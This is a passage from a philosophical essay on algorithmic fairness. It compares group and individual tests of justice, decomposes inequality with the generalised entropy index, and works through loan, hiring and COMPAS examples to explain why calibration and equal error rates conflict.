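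A relational egalitarian, then, can conclude very little from the numbers in the four-person comparison. If the members of X give orders to the members of Y and despise them, the split society is unjust, and it would still be unjust if X paid each member of Y 10 to obey. If X and Y are two villages that have never dealt with each other, there may be no injustice between them.

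## Using group comparisons to test justice between individuals

Someone who thinks justice concerns only how individuals fare can still have a good reason to compare groups. Suppose everyone who would do a job well ought to get an interview. An employer who met that standard perfectly would not need to compare men and women, since no one would have a complaint. But real employers make mistakes, and it seems to matter whether those mistakes affect all sorts of people or mostly women.

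*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) builds an account of group fairness on this idea. A theory of distributive justice describes an ideal distribution of benefits among individuals. No real decision system reaches its ideal, so some people get less than they should. On this account, measures of group fairness show whether departures from the ideal fall more heavily on some groups than on others, not whether the ideal has been reached. The paper calls such uneven departures "structural injustices", a narrower use of the phrase than Young's because it covers only what the data from one decision system can show.

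### Two tests for an imperfect system

Take an ideal on which equally deserving people should get the same benefit from a decision. Write $u_i$ for the benefit to person $i$. The test between individuals requires, for any two equally deserving people $i$ and $j$,

$$u_i = u_j$$

Almost every real system fails this test, so we have to measure how far it falls short, for example by the variance of the benefits, and decide how much is tolerable. The test between groups requires the average benefit to be the same in any two groups $a$ and $b$:

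$$E(U \mid A=a) = E(U \mid A=b)$$

A system can come close to passing the individual test and clearly fail the group test. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a teacher whose students all deserve a B, but who is biased against a small group and gives its members a C. Suppose there are 100 students, 10 of them in the small group, and a B is worth 3 points and a C is worth 2. The variance of the grades is only 0.09, because 90 students got the grade they deserved. Somebody who looked only at the variance might call the marking approximately just, even though one group averages 3 points and the other averages 2.

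Groups can also have similar outcomes when individuals with the same claim are treated unequally. Suppose a bank clerk tosses a coin to decide each loan application. About half of the applicants who could repay get a loan and the rest get nothing, which is a large inequality between people with the same claim. Yet race and gender don't affect the decisions, and if many people from each group apply, the groups' approval rates will be close.

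The right group test depends on the ideal. Suppose the ideal is that everyone should have enough, so that $u_i > t$ for some threshold $t$. If 95% of people reach the threshold, we might say that the society nearly meets the ideal, but the 5% who fall short could make up the whole of one group. Hertweck and colleagues therefore propose comparing the share of each group that has enough:

$$P(U>t \mid A=a) = P(U>t \mid A=b)$$

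Two groups can also pass this test when only 1% of each has enough, so passing it doesn't show that the society is close to its ideal.

Comparing average benefits would give the wrong answer here. Suppose a person needs 10 units of food to survive. In one group of 100, 95 people have 10.2 units and 5 have none, so the average is 9.69. In another group of 100, 95 people have 9 units and 5 have 40, so the average is 10.55. In the second group 95 people will starve, compared with 5 in the first, even though only the second group's average is above 10. So we can't turn a theory about individuals into a group measure simply by replacing "each individual" with "the average member of each group".

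The last example concerns maximin, the view that we should make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Here are two ways in which six people might earn hourly wages:

| | €10 | €20 | €30 | €40 | €50 | €60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | Anna | Berta | Anton | Basti | Adriana | Barbara |
| Second list | Berta | Basti | Barbara | Anna | Anton | Adriana |

The people whose names begin with B belong to a marginalised group, and the two groups have roughly equal talent and motivation for the job. The lowest wage is €10 in both lists, so maximin ranks them equally. Hertweck and colleagues think someone who accepts maximin and also cares about structural injustice should prefer the first list, because the three lowest wages in the second all go to the B group. For a large population, they would look at the worst-off 5%. Fairness might then require that members of each group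 be equally likely to fall into that 5%, or that the worst-off 5% of each group be equally well off.

### Why race and not initial letters

Both wage lists contain the same six wages. If justice concerns individuals, then moving the €10 wage from Anna to Berta seems to leave things exactly as bad as before, since one person still earns €10. Calling the uneven pattern a structural injustice does not show that it is unjust. Without the word "marginalised", the example is about people sorted by the first letter of their names, much like the surnames in Lyon's example, where a gap in averages did not seem to matter in itself. The argument therefore lacks a reason why uneven departures by race should matter more than uneven departures by initial letter.

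Hertweck and colleagues also stipulate that the wage gap is statistically significant and results from unequal opportunities. The example depends heavily on these stipulations, because the second list alone would be weak evidence of unequal opportunities. If an employer handed out the six wages at random, the three people in the B group would get the three lowest wages one time in 20.

The best reply appeals to chances, as the argument about health did. We can't observe one person's chance of a favourable decision, because each person gets only one result, but we can estimate the average chance of many people who share a trait. So when we have reason to think the trait caused a gap between groups, the gap is evidence that some people had worse chances than equally deserving others.

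This explains what the teacher did wrong beyond making ten mistakes. A student who deserves a B and gets a C might have had a tired teacher. When all ten members of one group get a C and nobody else does, the most likely explanation is that those ten never had the same chance as the others. The clerk with the coin gave every applicant the same chance, so applicants can't complain of unequal chances, though those who could repay may reasonably object that their applications deserved more thought.

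The argument doesn't mention race, and it could also apply to people grouped by initial. Suppose a clerk approves loans in alphabetical order until the money runs out. Ms Zhang then has a worse chance than Mr Adams, and an auditor could discover this by comparing approval rates by initial. But usually nobody pays attention to initials, so a gap in rates will be a coincidence. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) counts a group as relevant only if membership has at least a weak causal link to the inequality, and conjectures that this will make it harder to draw groups arbitrarily just to make their rates match. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) states the requirement as a plausible expectation that membership directly or indirectly causes inequalities. Race easily meets this requirement in a racist society, but initials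 would rarely meet it anywhere.

Race is also socially salient, so a black applicant may be treated the same way at the next bank, while Ms Zhang probably won't be. Anyone who cares how individual lives go has reason to worry more about mistakes that repeatedly affect the same people.

Some philosophers would exclude the case of the alphabetical clerk. According to *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Moreau thinks that a group needs protection only if it is socially salient, experiences subordination and has less power than others, so the law need not protect people with bushy eyebrows. Eidelson would count hiring by hair or eye colour as discrimination even where neither trait is socially salient, though he leaves open whether it is wrongful. The argument from chances is closer to Eidelson's position. On that argument, a single decision can be unfair even if the trait behind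 it is not socially salient, although salience makes it more likely that the trait has affected many decisions.

I think the reply from chances succeeds, but it makes a gap between groups only a piece of evidence. A gap may have an innocent cause, and equal averages may hide an injustice. Suppose the teacher responds to the complaint by raising five of the ten students from a C to an A, worth 4 points, and leaving the other five with a C. Both groups now average 3 points, yet she has still given all ten the wrong grade. An auditor who treats the averages as evidence still has reason to check how she marks, while one who requires only equal averages has no further complaint.

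### Splitting inequality into two parts

To notice what the teacher has done, we need to measure inequality inside the groups as well as between them. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrowed a measure for this from economists who study incomes. If person $i$ has benefit $b_i$ and the average benefit is $\mu$, write $q_i = b_i/\mu$. For $n$ people, the generalised entropy index is

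$$I_\alpha = \frac{1}{n\,\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_i (q_i^{\alpha}-1)$$

The index is 0 when everyone has the same benefit. It falls when someone with more gives to someone with less, as long as the two don't change places, and it stays the same if everybody's benefit doubles. The index gives more weight to differences among people who have very little when $\alpha$ is low, and among people who have a great deal when $\alpha$ is high. The formula doesn't work when $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, so economists use versions with logarithms for those values. With $\alpha = 2$, the index is the variance divided by twice the square of the average.

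Like the variance, the index splits exactly into a between-group and a within-group part. Write $p_g$ for group $g$'s share of the population, $q_g$ for its average benefit divided by the overall average, and $I_\alpha(g)$ for the index among its members alone. Then

$$I_\alpha = \underbrace{\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_g p_g\,(q_g^{\alpha}-1)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g p_g\,q_g^{\alpha}\,I_\alpha(g)}_{\text{within groups}}$$

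*Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026) points out that the Gini coefficient, perhaps the best-known measure of income inequality, generally does not divide so neatly.

Here is the split for two ways of sharing 16 units among four people, with $\alpha = 2$:

| Group X | Group Y | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 2 and 2 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
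| 8 and 0 | 8 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When both members of X have 6 and both members of Y have 2, the group averages are 1.5 and 0.5 times the overall average of 4. The between-group part is therefore $\frac{1}{4}[(1.5^2-1)+(0.5^2-1)] = 0.125$, and the within-group part is 0 because the members of each group have the same amount. When each group has one member with 8 and one with 0, both averages are 4 and the between-group part is 0. The index inside each group is $\frac{1}{4}[(2^2-1)+(0^2-1)] = 0.5$, and since each group contains half the people, the within-group part is also 0.5.

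Moving from the first distribution to the second achieves parity between the groups but makes total inequality four times as high. Two people who had something now have nothing. *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* (Jin, Gim and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that the between-group part of inequality can be 0 while the total is positive. Parity can also be achieved without increasing total inequality. If each member of X gave 2 units to a different member of Y, all four would have 4.

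Speicher and colleagues prove that pursuing parity alone can make total unfairness worse. Suppose one developer considers all the models that are accurate enough and picks the one with the least total unfairness, while another picks the one with the smallest between-group part. If the between-group parts of their two models differ, the second model must have more inequality within groups and more in total. This is because the first model has the lowest total, so a model with a smaller between-group part must have a larger within-group part.

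With $\alpha = 2$, each group's weight in the within-group part depends on the square of its average. If two groups of equal size average 6 and 2, the same proportional inequality counts nine times as much in the richer group. An egalitarian who worries most about people at the bottom may find this odd. With $\alpha = 0$, each group's weight is its share of the population, but then a single person with nothing makes the index infinite.

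### Applying the index to the hiring case

To use the index, the employer must decide what counts as a benefit. One option is to count an interview as 1 and no interview as 0. Speicher and colleagues propose another for cases where people can deserve different decisions:

$$b_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i + 1$$

A correct decision then counts as 1, interviewing someone who would not be a good employee counts as 2, and rejecting someone who would be counts as 0. The table shows the results of both options for the employer's 400 applicants, before and after the correction that gives 75 interviews to each sex, again with $\alpha = 2$ and assuming that the employer picks at random among applicants of the same sex with the same score.

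| What counts as a benefit | Between, before | Total, before | Between, after | Total, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an interview | 0.056 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.833 |
| Getting at least the decision one deserves | 0.001 | 0.109 | 0.003 | 0.151 |

If the benefit is an interview, the correction can't change total inequality, because there are 150 interviews either way. It only moves 0.056 from the between-group part to the within-group part. If the benefit depends on desert, the correction increases total inequality, because mistaken decisions rise from 80 to 110. The between-group part also rises, and men now do worse on average.

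These figures aren't enough to determine whether the correction is fair, because the desert measure treats the employer's records of who would be a good employee as accurate. If managers have underrated women, some of the apparent mistakes are not mistakes.

The small between-group parts also don't show that gender hardly matters. Before the correction, men were twice as likely as women to get an interview, yet only a fifteenth of the inequality in interviews lay between the sexes. When most applicants get no interview and the rest get one, any large group will contain a lot of inequality. Much of that inequality may be justified, because the employer has good reason to interview people with high scores rather than low ones. The relative size of the two parts therefore can't show which is the greater injustice.

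### Experiments with the index

Speicher and colleagues ran the first experiments with the index, using models that were small by present standards and two data sets already familiar in fairness research. The Adult data set covered 44,434 people, and the models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The other covered 5,786 defendants assessed by the COMPAS program, and the models predicted who would not commit another crime within two years. The researchers trained three standard kinds of model and varied how many people received the unfavourable prediction. For one of the models on the COMPAS data, total unfairness reached almost 0.6, while the part between groups defined by race and gender never rose above 0.01.

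They then applied an existing method that constrains the gap in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. A false negative here is a person the model classes as likely to reoffend but who would not have done so. As they tightened the constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and over part of the range total unfairness rose as well. So the danger in the four-person example is real, although one constraint on one data set can't show how common it is.

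More recent work suggests developers can sometimes avoid it. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) compares several training methods on Adult and on a data set about public health insurance, with groups defined by sex or race. One method, CNACR, reduced within-group unfairness in every setting, by 2.6% to about 11% compared with an ordinary model. None of the other methods that act during training did so.

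Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, used the index to study how recommendation systems share attention among sellers, game publishers and breweries. These are not racial or gender groups, but the results show the risk of relying on a single figure. On data about video games, one method lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.918 to 0.894, suggesting less inequality, but raised the index with $\alpha = 0$ from 9.5 to 13.2, probably because the sellers with the least attention had fallen further behind. The split between within-group and between-group inequality also depended on how the researchers defined the groups. On the gaming platform Steam, most of the inequality lay within groups when they sorted publishers by catalogue size, but a much larger share lay between groups when they sorted them by how much people had played their games.

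Li and colleagues add that the split describes a distribution and does not identify its causes. A case in *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for scientific analysis, illustrates this with research grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1985 and 2020. Differences within groups contribute more to the inequality in funding than differences between groups, whether analysts group the lead researchers by career stage, gender, race or degree. But the data cover only researchers who won grants. If reviewers had turned down most black applicants and funded the rest generously, the between-group part could still have been small.

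### How finely to divide people

An employer who checks interview rates by race and then by gender can miss a disadvantage that affects only people with a particular combination of the two. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, quotes an example from the computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues. Suppose there are equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and the employer interviews all the black men, all the white women and nobody else. Half of each race and half of each gender get an interview, but no black woman does. With $\alpha = 2$, the split is:

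| Groups compared | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 0 | 0.5 |
| Men and women | 0 | 0.5 |
| All four combinations | 0.5 | 0 |

Face recognition is a less extreme example. In tests by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that Kong reports, programs from three companies made errors on at most 0.3% of white men, 7.1% of white women and 12% of black men. For black women, the rates were between 20.8% and 34.7%. Even the lowest of these is higher than the worst rates for white women and black men added together. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined the term "intersectionality", had argued that black women can face discrimination greater than the sum of the racism that black men face and the sexism that white women face.

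These examples support using finer groups, but finer groups also raise the measured between-group part of inequality for a purely mathematical reason. Speicher and colleagues prove that this part can never fall when existing groups are divided further. If each person were a group of one, all the inequality would be between groups. As expected, *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) found that between-group fairness in job and music recommendations generally got worse as the number of groups grew.

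Some of this increase is due to chance. If we sort $n$ people into $k$ groups at random, the between-group part with $\alpha = 2$ will on average be $(k-1)/(n-1)$ of the total. For the employer's 400 applicants, that is about 0.25% with two groups, 16% with 64 groups and 50% with 200 pairs. An auditor who finds a larger between-group part after dividing people more finely should check whether it exceeds what random groups of the same sizes would produce.

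Dividing people into smaller groups also has no natural stopping point. Black women may be rich or poor, disabled or not, citizens or immigrants. With $n$ traits that each take two values, there are $2^n$ combinations, so 30 traits give more than a billion groups, most of them empty. Kong argues that people who define fairness as parity between such groups face a dilemma. If they include every combination, they end up comparing individuals and lose sight of racism and sexism. If they stop earlier, they have to choose which groups to protect, and the choice looks arbitrary.

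Kearns and colleagues consider only groups large enough for reliable statistics. This is sensible advice about what an auditor can measure, but a poor way to decide who has a complaint. Kong objects that a group may be rare in the data because its members are oppressed.

The argument from chances gives a better stopping point. We should divide a group further when we have reason to think that the extra trait changes how people are treated. Kong imagines a firm where Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees have done well, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees have not. Before protecting the second group, we would want to know whether managers look down on West Coast universities or whether a few people happened to leave. Asian women at the same firm were hardly ever promoted, and in their case we already have a familiar explanation to investigate. This test is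 not arbitrary, but applying it requires knowledge of society that the firm's data may not contain, and people will disagree about it. Kong is right that deciding which groups are relevant is partly political.

Another approach avoids dividing people into groups. Liu, Usunier and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, use the fact that people tend to form ties with others like themselves. They compare averages that give more weight to people who are close in the network, rather than comparing each person with a group average. This avoids having to decide how many groups to use, and nobody has to record their race. But it works only if friendships follow the divisions that matter for justice, and people also make friends for other reasons, such as a shared taste in music.

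For very small groups, the best evidence may come from observing individual cases rather than from statistics. Kong discusses the body scanners at US airports, whose operators have to press a button for "male" or "female" before each scan. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, sets off an alarm whichever button the operator presses, because the scanner compares each body with a standard male or female shape. A table of false alarms by gender would not reveal this problem if its only categories were male and female, but anyone who watched the operator choose a button could see it after one passenger.

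## Choosing the fairness measure that the principle supports

Suppose a bank has 100 loans to give and 200 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Of the applicants in A, 40 would repay a loan, and of those in B, 60 would. With a perfect predictor, the bank would lend to exactly these 100 people. An egalitarian who thinks A should get as many loans as B might ask for statistical parity instead, which here means 50 loans for each group. The bank must then lend to at least 10 people in A who will default and refuse at least 10 in B who would have repaid.

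| | Perfect predictor | Statistical parity |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to A | 40 | 50 |
| Loans to B | 60 | 50 |
| Borrowers in A who default | 0 | 10 |
| People in B refused who would have repaid | 0 | 10 |
| True positive rate in A | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate in B | 100% | 83% |

Each policy equalises something different. With the perfect predictor, everyone who would repay gets a loan, whatever their group, and every borrower repays. With statistical parity, the groups get equal numbers of loans, but a person in B who would repay has a smaller chance of getting a loan than such a person in A. Also, only 80% of A's borrowers repay, compared with all of B's. So the instruction to "equalise across groups" doesn't determine which policy the bank should adopt.

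Regulators can choose a measure without establishing why it is the right one. US employment guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb that a firm may be liable for discrimination if it hires from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for another. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, report that vendors of hiring software treat this threshold as a hard limit. The perfect predictor would fail a similar rule for loans, because 40 is two-thirds of 60, while a split of 45 and 55 would pass. The rule gives no moral reason for comparing approval rates rather than error rates.

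### Separating effort from circumstance

To get from a principle to a measure, we have to decide which differences between applicants can justify treating them differently. One way is to use Roemer's distinction between circumstances, for which we should not hold a person responsible, and effort, for which we may. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applies this distinction to predictive models. "Effort" here covers anything for which people are accountable, which on some views includes talent. The paper leaves it to the people affected and to experts to decide what belongs in each category.

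Write $c$ for a person's circumstances, $e$ for her effort and $F$ for the distribution of benefits. The version of equal opportunity that Heidari and colleagues call Rawlsian requires, for any two sets of circumstances $c$ and $c'$,

$$F(\cdot \mid c, e) = F(\cdot \mid c', e)$$

People who have made the same effort should therefore have the same prospects. Roemer objects that circumstances affect how much effort people make. He replaces $e$ with $\pi$, a person's rank in effort among those who share her circumstances:

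$$F(\cdot \mid c, \pi) = F(\cdot \mid c', \pi)$$

Suppose we measure effort by years of education and count gender as a circumstance. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the Rawlsian version, Alice should have the same job prospects as Bob. On Roemer's version, she should have the same prospects as Ben, because each is the most educated of their gender, so Bob may end up with a worse job than Alice despite having the same education.

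To derive a measure, Heidari and colleagues compare the benefit $a$ that a person actually gets with the benefit $d$ that she deserves for her effort. They then require the difference, $u = a - d$, to have the same distribution in every group among people who are equally deserving. Different assumptions about $a$ and $d$ lead to different measures:

| Measure | What a person deserves | What a person gets |
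|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same as everyone else | The decision |
| Equal true and false positive rates | A favourable decision only if she meets the target | The decision |
| Equal predictive values | Whatever the model predicts | The actual outcome |

Statistical parity follows from the principle if we assume that everyone deserves a loan equally. We can then set $d = 1$ for all 200 applicants, so $u$ is 0 for those who get a loan and −1 for those who don't. The distribution of $u$ is the same in both groups exactly when the approval rates are the same. The assumption is hard to accept for bank loans, though it would be more plausible for emergency medical care.

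Roemer's ranks provide another route to statistical parity, without that assumption. Rank the applicants in each group by how likely they are to repay, and treat this as their rank in effort. If people at the same rank must have the same chance of a loan, the groups must have the same approval rate, because each group has the same share of its members at every rank:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \int_0^1 P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \pi, A=a)\, d\pi$$

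A bank that follows this rule and wants few defaults will lend to the top 50 in each group. Of the two people ranked 45th, only the one in A will default, but each has done better than 55 others from the same background.

Heidari and colleagues instead link luck egalitarianism to equal predictive values, meaning that a given prediction is equally likely to be right in every group. They compare the odd-sounding idea that people deserve what a model predicts to drink-driving laws, which punish all drunk drivers for the risk they create, even though few of them cause an accident. But their proof treats "positive" and "negative" as the only two ranks, which doesn't fit Roemer's rule well. In the loan example, the perfect predictor has equal predictive values, yet the person ranked 50th in B gets a loan and the person ranked 50th in A doesn't.

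Calling equal error rates "Rawlsian" is also misleading. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) summarises Rawls's view as requiring that equally talented babies have equal life prospects. In lending, equal true positive rates mean equal approval rates among adults who would repay a loan now, after perhaps twenty years of unequal schooling. This matches Rawls's principle only if talent and willingness alone determine who would repay. Heidari and colleagues themselves warn that past injustice may have affected the outcomes in the data.

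### Whether groups differ in responsible choice

Luck egalitarians want equal outcomes only between groups whose members have made similar choices, so their case for statistical parity assumes that the groups do not differ in the choices their members are responsible for. Roemer's method builds in this assumption by treating any difference between two groups' distributions of effort as part of their circumstances.

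Hertweck and colleagues argue that if two groups start life with the same potential, it seems unlikely that more people in one group would make bad choices without some cause outside their control. For example, if more people in one group borrow for risky businesses, employers may have kept them out of steady jobs.

This reasoning is strong for race and sex, because people don't choose them and the groups are so large that individual differences should average out. It is weaker for groups that people join as adults. A religious movement that preaches thrift may attract careful people, so its members may repay loans more often partly because of choices they made before joining.

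The assumption can also be true of a whole population but false of the people who apply. Suppose men and women are equally careful with money, but men apply whenever they want a loan and women apply only when they are sure they can repay. The women who apply will then repay more often than the men who do. A bank would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to men's circumstances, although upbringing may have made the women more cautious about applying.

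People disagree about which influences justify a difference. Hertweck and colleagues mention the view that parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this makes some children more able than others. On this view, if bedtime reading is more common in some cultures, the resulting gap between groups would be just. A luck egalitarian would disagree, since no child chooses whether her parents read to her.

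If poverty excuses the lower repayment rate in A, it should also excuse a poor applicant in B. But when the bank ranks people only within A and B, this applicant has to compete with richer people in B. Roemer's reasoning therefore supports ranking rich and poor separately within each group, and approving the same share of applicants in all four subgroups. Anyone who uses it to justify parity by race alone needs to explain why race is the only circumstance that counts.

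### What the records are taken to show

In the loan example we know who would repay, but a real bank has only records, such as income and past payments. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities we would like to base a decision on from the measurements we have. Since nobody can observe the qualities directly, we have to make an assumption about them.

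One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements reflect the qualities accurately, so an observed difference between groups is real. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of the qualities, so a large difference in the measurements reflects bias. Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different kind of procedure. If the measurements are accurate, a bank can treat people with similar abilities alike by treating similar records alike. If the groups have almost the same distribution of abilities, the bank can avoid creating a difference between them by giving them similar outcomes.

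The truth may lie between the two. Suppose the records suggest that 40 people in group A and 60 in group B would repay, when the true figures are 45 and 55. A bank that relies on its records will lend too little to A, while one that gives each group 50 loans will lend too little to B. Friedler and colleagues show that neither kind of procedure avoids discrimination in a case like this, where biased measurement exaggerates a real difference.

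"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups do differ, but only because of things outside people's control, such as bad schools, and that the decision should ignore the difference. Friedler and colleagues use a single axiom for both meanings because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues think the two need separating. They use the term measurement bias for records that misrepresent people's abilities, and "life's bias" for cases where people with the same potential at birth develop different abilities.

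They illustrate this with an example from Binns in which women have worse repayment records than men. One possible explanation is that lenders let men pay late without penalty, which is measurement bias. Another is that women are more often single parents and so find it harder to repay, which is life's bias. In both cases the women can complain of unfairness, but the consequences of lending to more of them differ. If the records are wrong, the bank will find reliable borrowers it had overlooked. If single parenthood is the cause, some of the extra borrowers will default, and somebody will have to bear the loss.

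A bank can partly find out which explanation is right by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay. This could reveal whether the records understate women's likelihood of repaying, but not whether a real difference in repayment is just.

The outcome a model predicts can also be a bad measure. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes an American algorithm that was meant to find patients with high medical needs but used the cost of their care as a proxy. As a result, fewer black patients received the support they needed. An auditor who treated cost as the target could have found equal error rates and missed the problem.

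Hertweck and colleagues give a counterexample in each direction to the rule that statistical parity should be required exactly when groups have equal potential at birth and the observed gap comes from measurement bias or injustice. In the first, a painful and life-shortening disorder is more common in one group because discrimination has forced its members to live near polluting factories. A perfect test identifies which unborn children will have the disorder, and a treatment during pregnancy cures it but causes monthly migraines. Doctors will treat more children in the polluted neighbourhoods. To reach parity, they would have to leave a sick child untreated or give a healthy child migraines. Nobody has a reason to want equal treatment rates in this case, even though the cause of the gap is unjust.

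In the other case, a flood hits a city and its suburbs, and an algorithm sends rescue drones where they will save the most people. One group lives mainly in the densely populated city, so its members are perhaps ten times as likely to survive as members of the other group. The groups live apart only because people have a mild and innocent preference for neighbours like themselves. Hertweck and colleagues think it would still be fairer to give the groups more equal chances of rescue, though we should balance this against the number of lives saved.

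The flood case is less convincing, as they admit. A suburban resident can complain that the algorithm gave her a small chance because of where she lives. Her complaint would be the same if her neighbours came from both groups, so it supports equal chances for city and suburban residents more directly than equal chances for the two groups.

### Whose benefit, which groups and which claims

The treatment case depends on what the decision does for each person. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, put this into a general scheme for choosing a measure. The designer specifies how much each outcome benefits the people affected, which groups to compare, and which differences give people unequal claims to the benefit. The designer also chooses a pattern of distribution, such as equality or a guaranteed minimum. If the pattern is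 equality, the requirement for groups $a$ and $b$ is

$$E(U \mid J=j, A=a) = E(U \mid J=j, A=b)$$

Here $U$ is the benefit, and $J$ is whatever distinguishes people with different claims. The standard measures are special cases:

| Measure | People with equal claims | Assumption about benefit in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | All applicants | A loan is worth the same to everyone, including people who will default |
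| Equal true positive rates | Those who would repay | A loan is worth the same to everyone who would repay |
| Equal predictive values among borrowers | Those who got a loan | The difference in benefit between repaying and defaulting is the same in both groups |

The assumption about benefit matters a great deal. Count a repaid loan as worth 1 to the borrower, a refusal as 0, and a loan that ends in default as $v$. With the perfect predictor, the average benefit is 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B. With statistical parity, it is $0.4 + 0.1v$ in A and 0.5 in B, so the gap is

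$$0.5 - (0.4 + 0.1v) = 0.1 - 0.1v$$

Parity closes the gap only if $v = 1$, that is, if borrowers who default benefit as much from their loans as those who repay. If a default leaves the borrower no better or worse off than a refusal, parity halves the gap from 0.2 to 0.1. If a default harms him as much as a repaid loan would have helped him, the gap is still 0.2. So a luck egalitarian who wants equal welfare can't assume that the principle requires equal numbers of loans.

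The case for equal true positive rates depends on a different assumption, that people who would default have no claim worth comparing. This may be reasonable if they chose to be careless, but it is much less so if an employer's prejudice keeps their wages too low to repay. For a follower of Rawls, $J$ would have to be native talent and willingness, which a bank doesn't observe. She might also doubt that the principle covers loans, since Rawls meant it for access to desirable positions. She could still apply it to loans that pay for training or for starting a business.

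A bank may also compare only applicants with the same income, because it holds that income can justify different decisions. Baumann and colleagues' scheme allows this, because $J$ can be any legitimate trait. But if discrimination has lowered incomes in A, the comparison will hide the effects of that discrimination. A designer who treats a trait as legitimate makes a moral judgement about how people came to have it.

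### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The perfect predictor is both calibrated and free of errors, so it satisfies calibration and equal error rates together. An imperfect predictor can't do so when the base rates differ. To see why, suppose the bank has a score that is either high or low. In both groups, 80% of people with a high score would repay, and 30% of people with a low score would. Since 40 people in A and 60 in B would repay, the numbers have to be:

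| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 20 | 60 |
| of these, would repay | 16 | 48 |
| Low score | 80 | 40 |
| of these, would repay | 24 | 12 |

If the bank lends only to people with high scores, it approves 16 of the 40 people in A who would repay and 48 of the 60 in B. The true positive rates are 40% and 80%. The false positive rates, the shares of would-be defaulters who get a loan, are about 7% and 30%. A given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in both groups, but people in A who would repay are half as likely to get a loan as their counterparts in B.

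Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that the conflict is general. Label each score with the share of people at that score who would repay. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals its base rate $p$. Now suppose that errors are balanced too, so that people who would repay have the same average score $x$ in both groups, and people who would default have the same average score $y$. Then in each group

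$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y = p, \quad\text{so}\quad y = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-x)$$

This gives $y = \tfrac{2}{3}(1-x)$ for A, where $p = 0.4$, and $y = \tfrac{3}{2}(1-x)$ for B, where $p = 0.6$. Both equations hold only if $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. With different base rates, then, only a perfect predictor meets both conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a predictor can come close to meeting both only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

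For yes-or-no predictions, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives a formula that connects the error rates. Write PPV for the share of positive predictions that are correct, and FPR and TPR for the false and true positive rates. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot \text{TPR}$$

This follows because, among people with positive predictions, the ratio of wrong to right predictions equals both $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ and $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}/(p\,\text{TPR})$.

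In the data on COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If positive predictions were equally reliable for both groups and the true positive rates were equal, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The ProPublica journalists who criticised COMPAS found that it was 1.9 times as high, so the difference in recorded base rates alone could account for a large part of that gap. But those rates count people who were rearrested, so they are biased if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct.

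Heidari and colleagues interpret the conflict as a disagreement about desert. Requiring equal error rates assumes that people deserve treatment according to what they would actually do, while requiring equal predictive values assumes that they deserve it according to what the model predicts. They argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable, so there is usually no moral reason to want both measures. This is right if desert is the only reason for choosing a measure. But a bank may also want calibrated scores because, if the same score means a different risk in each group, loan officers have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by race. Someone can reasonably worry about that and also think that people who would repay deserve equal chances, so giving up either measure would be a real loss to her.

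### When a measure is met and the injustice remains

Even a well-chosen measure can fail to detect an injustice. In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) argue that equal error rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fair treatment. They use an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden to show that equal error rates aren't necessary. An algorithm knows each person's exact chance of committing a crime and applies the same cut-off to everyone. The people happen to be split between two rooms, and those in one room have a higher chance on average. The error rates differ between the rooms, but nobody can complain, because moving to the other room would not have changed anyone's score.

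To show that equal error rates aren't sufficient, Di Bello and colleagues describe a jury that convicts black defendants more readily than white defendants on the same evidence. The prosecutors are biased too. They charge white people only when the evidence is strong, but charge black people even when it is weak. Here are some numbers to illustrate how the biases can cancel out:

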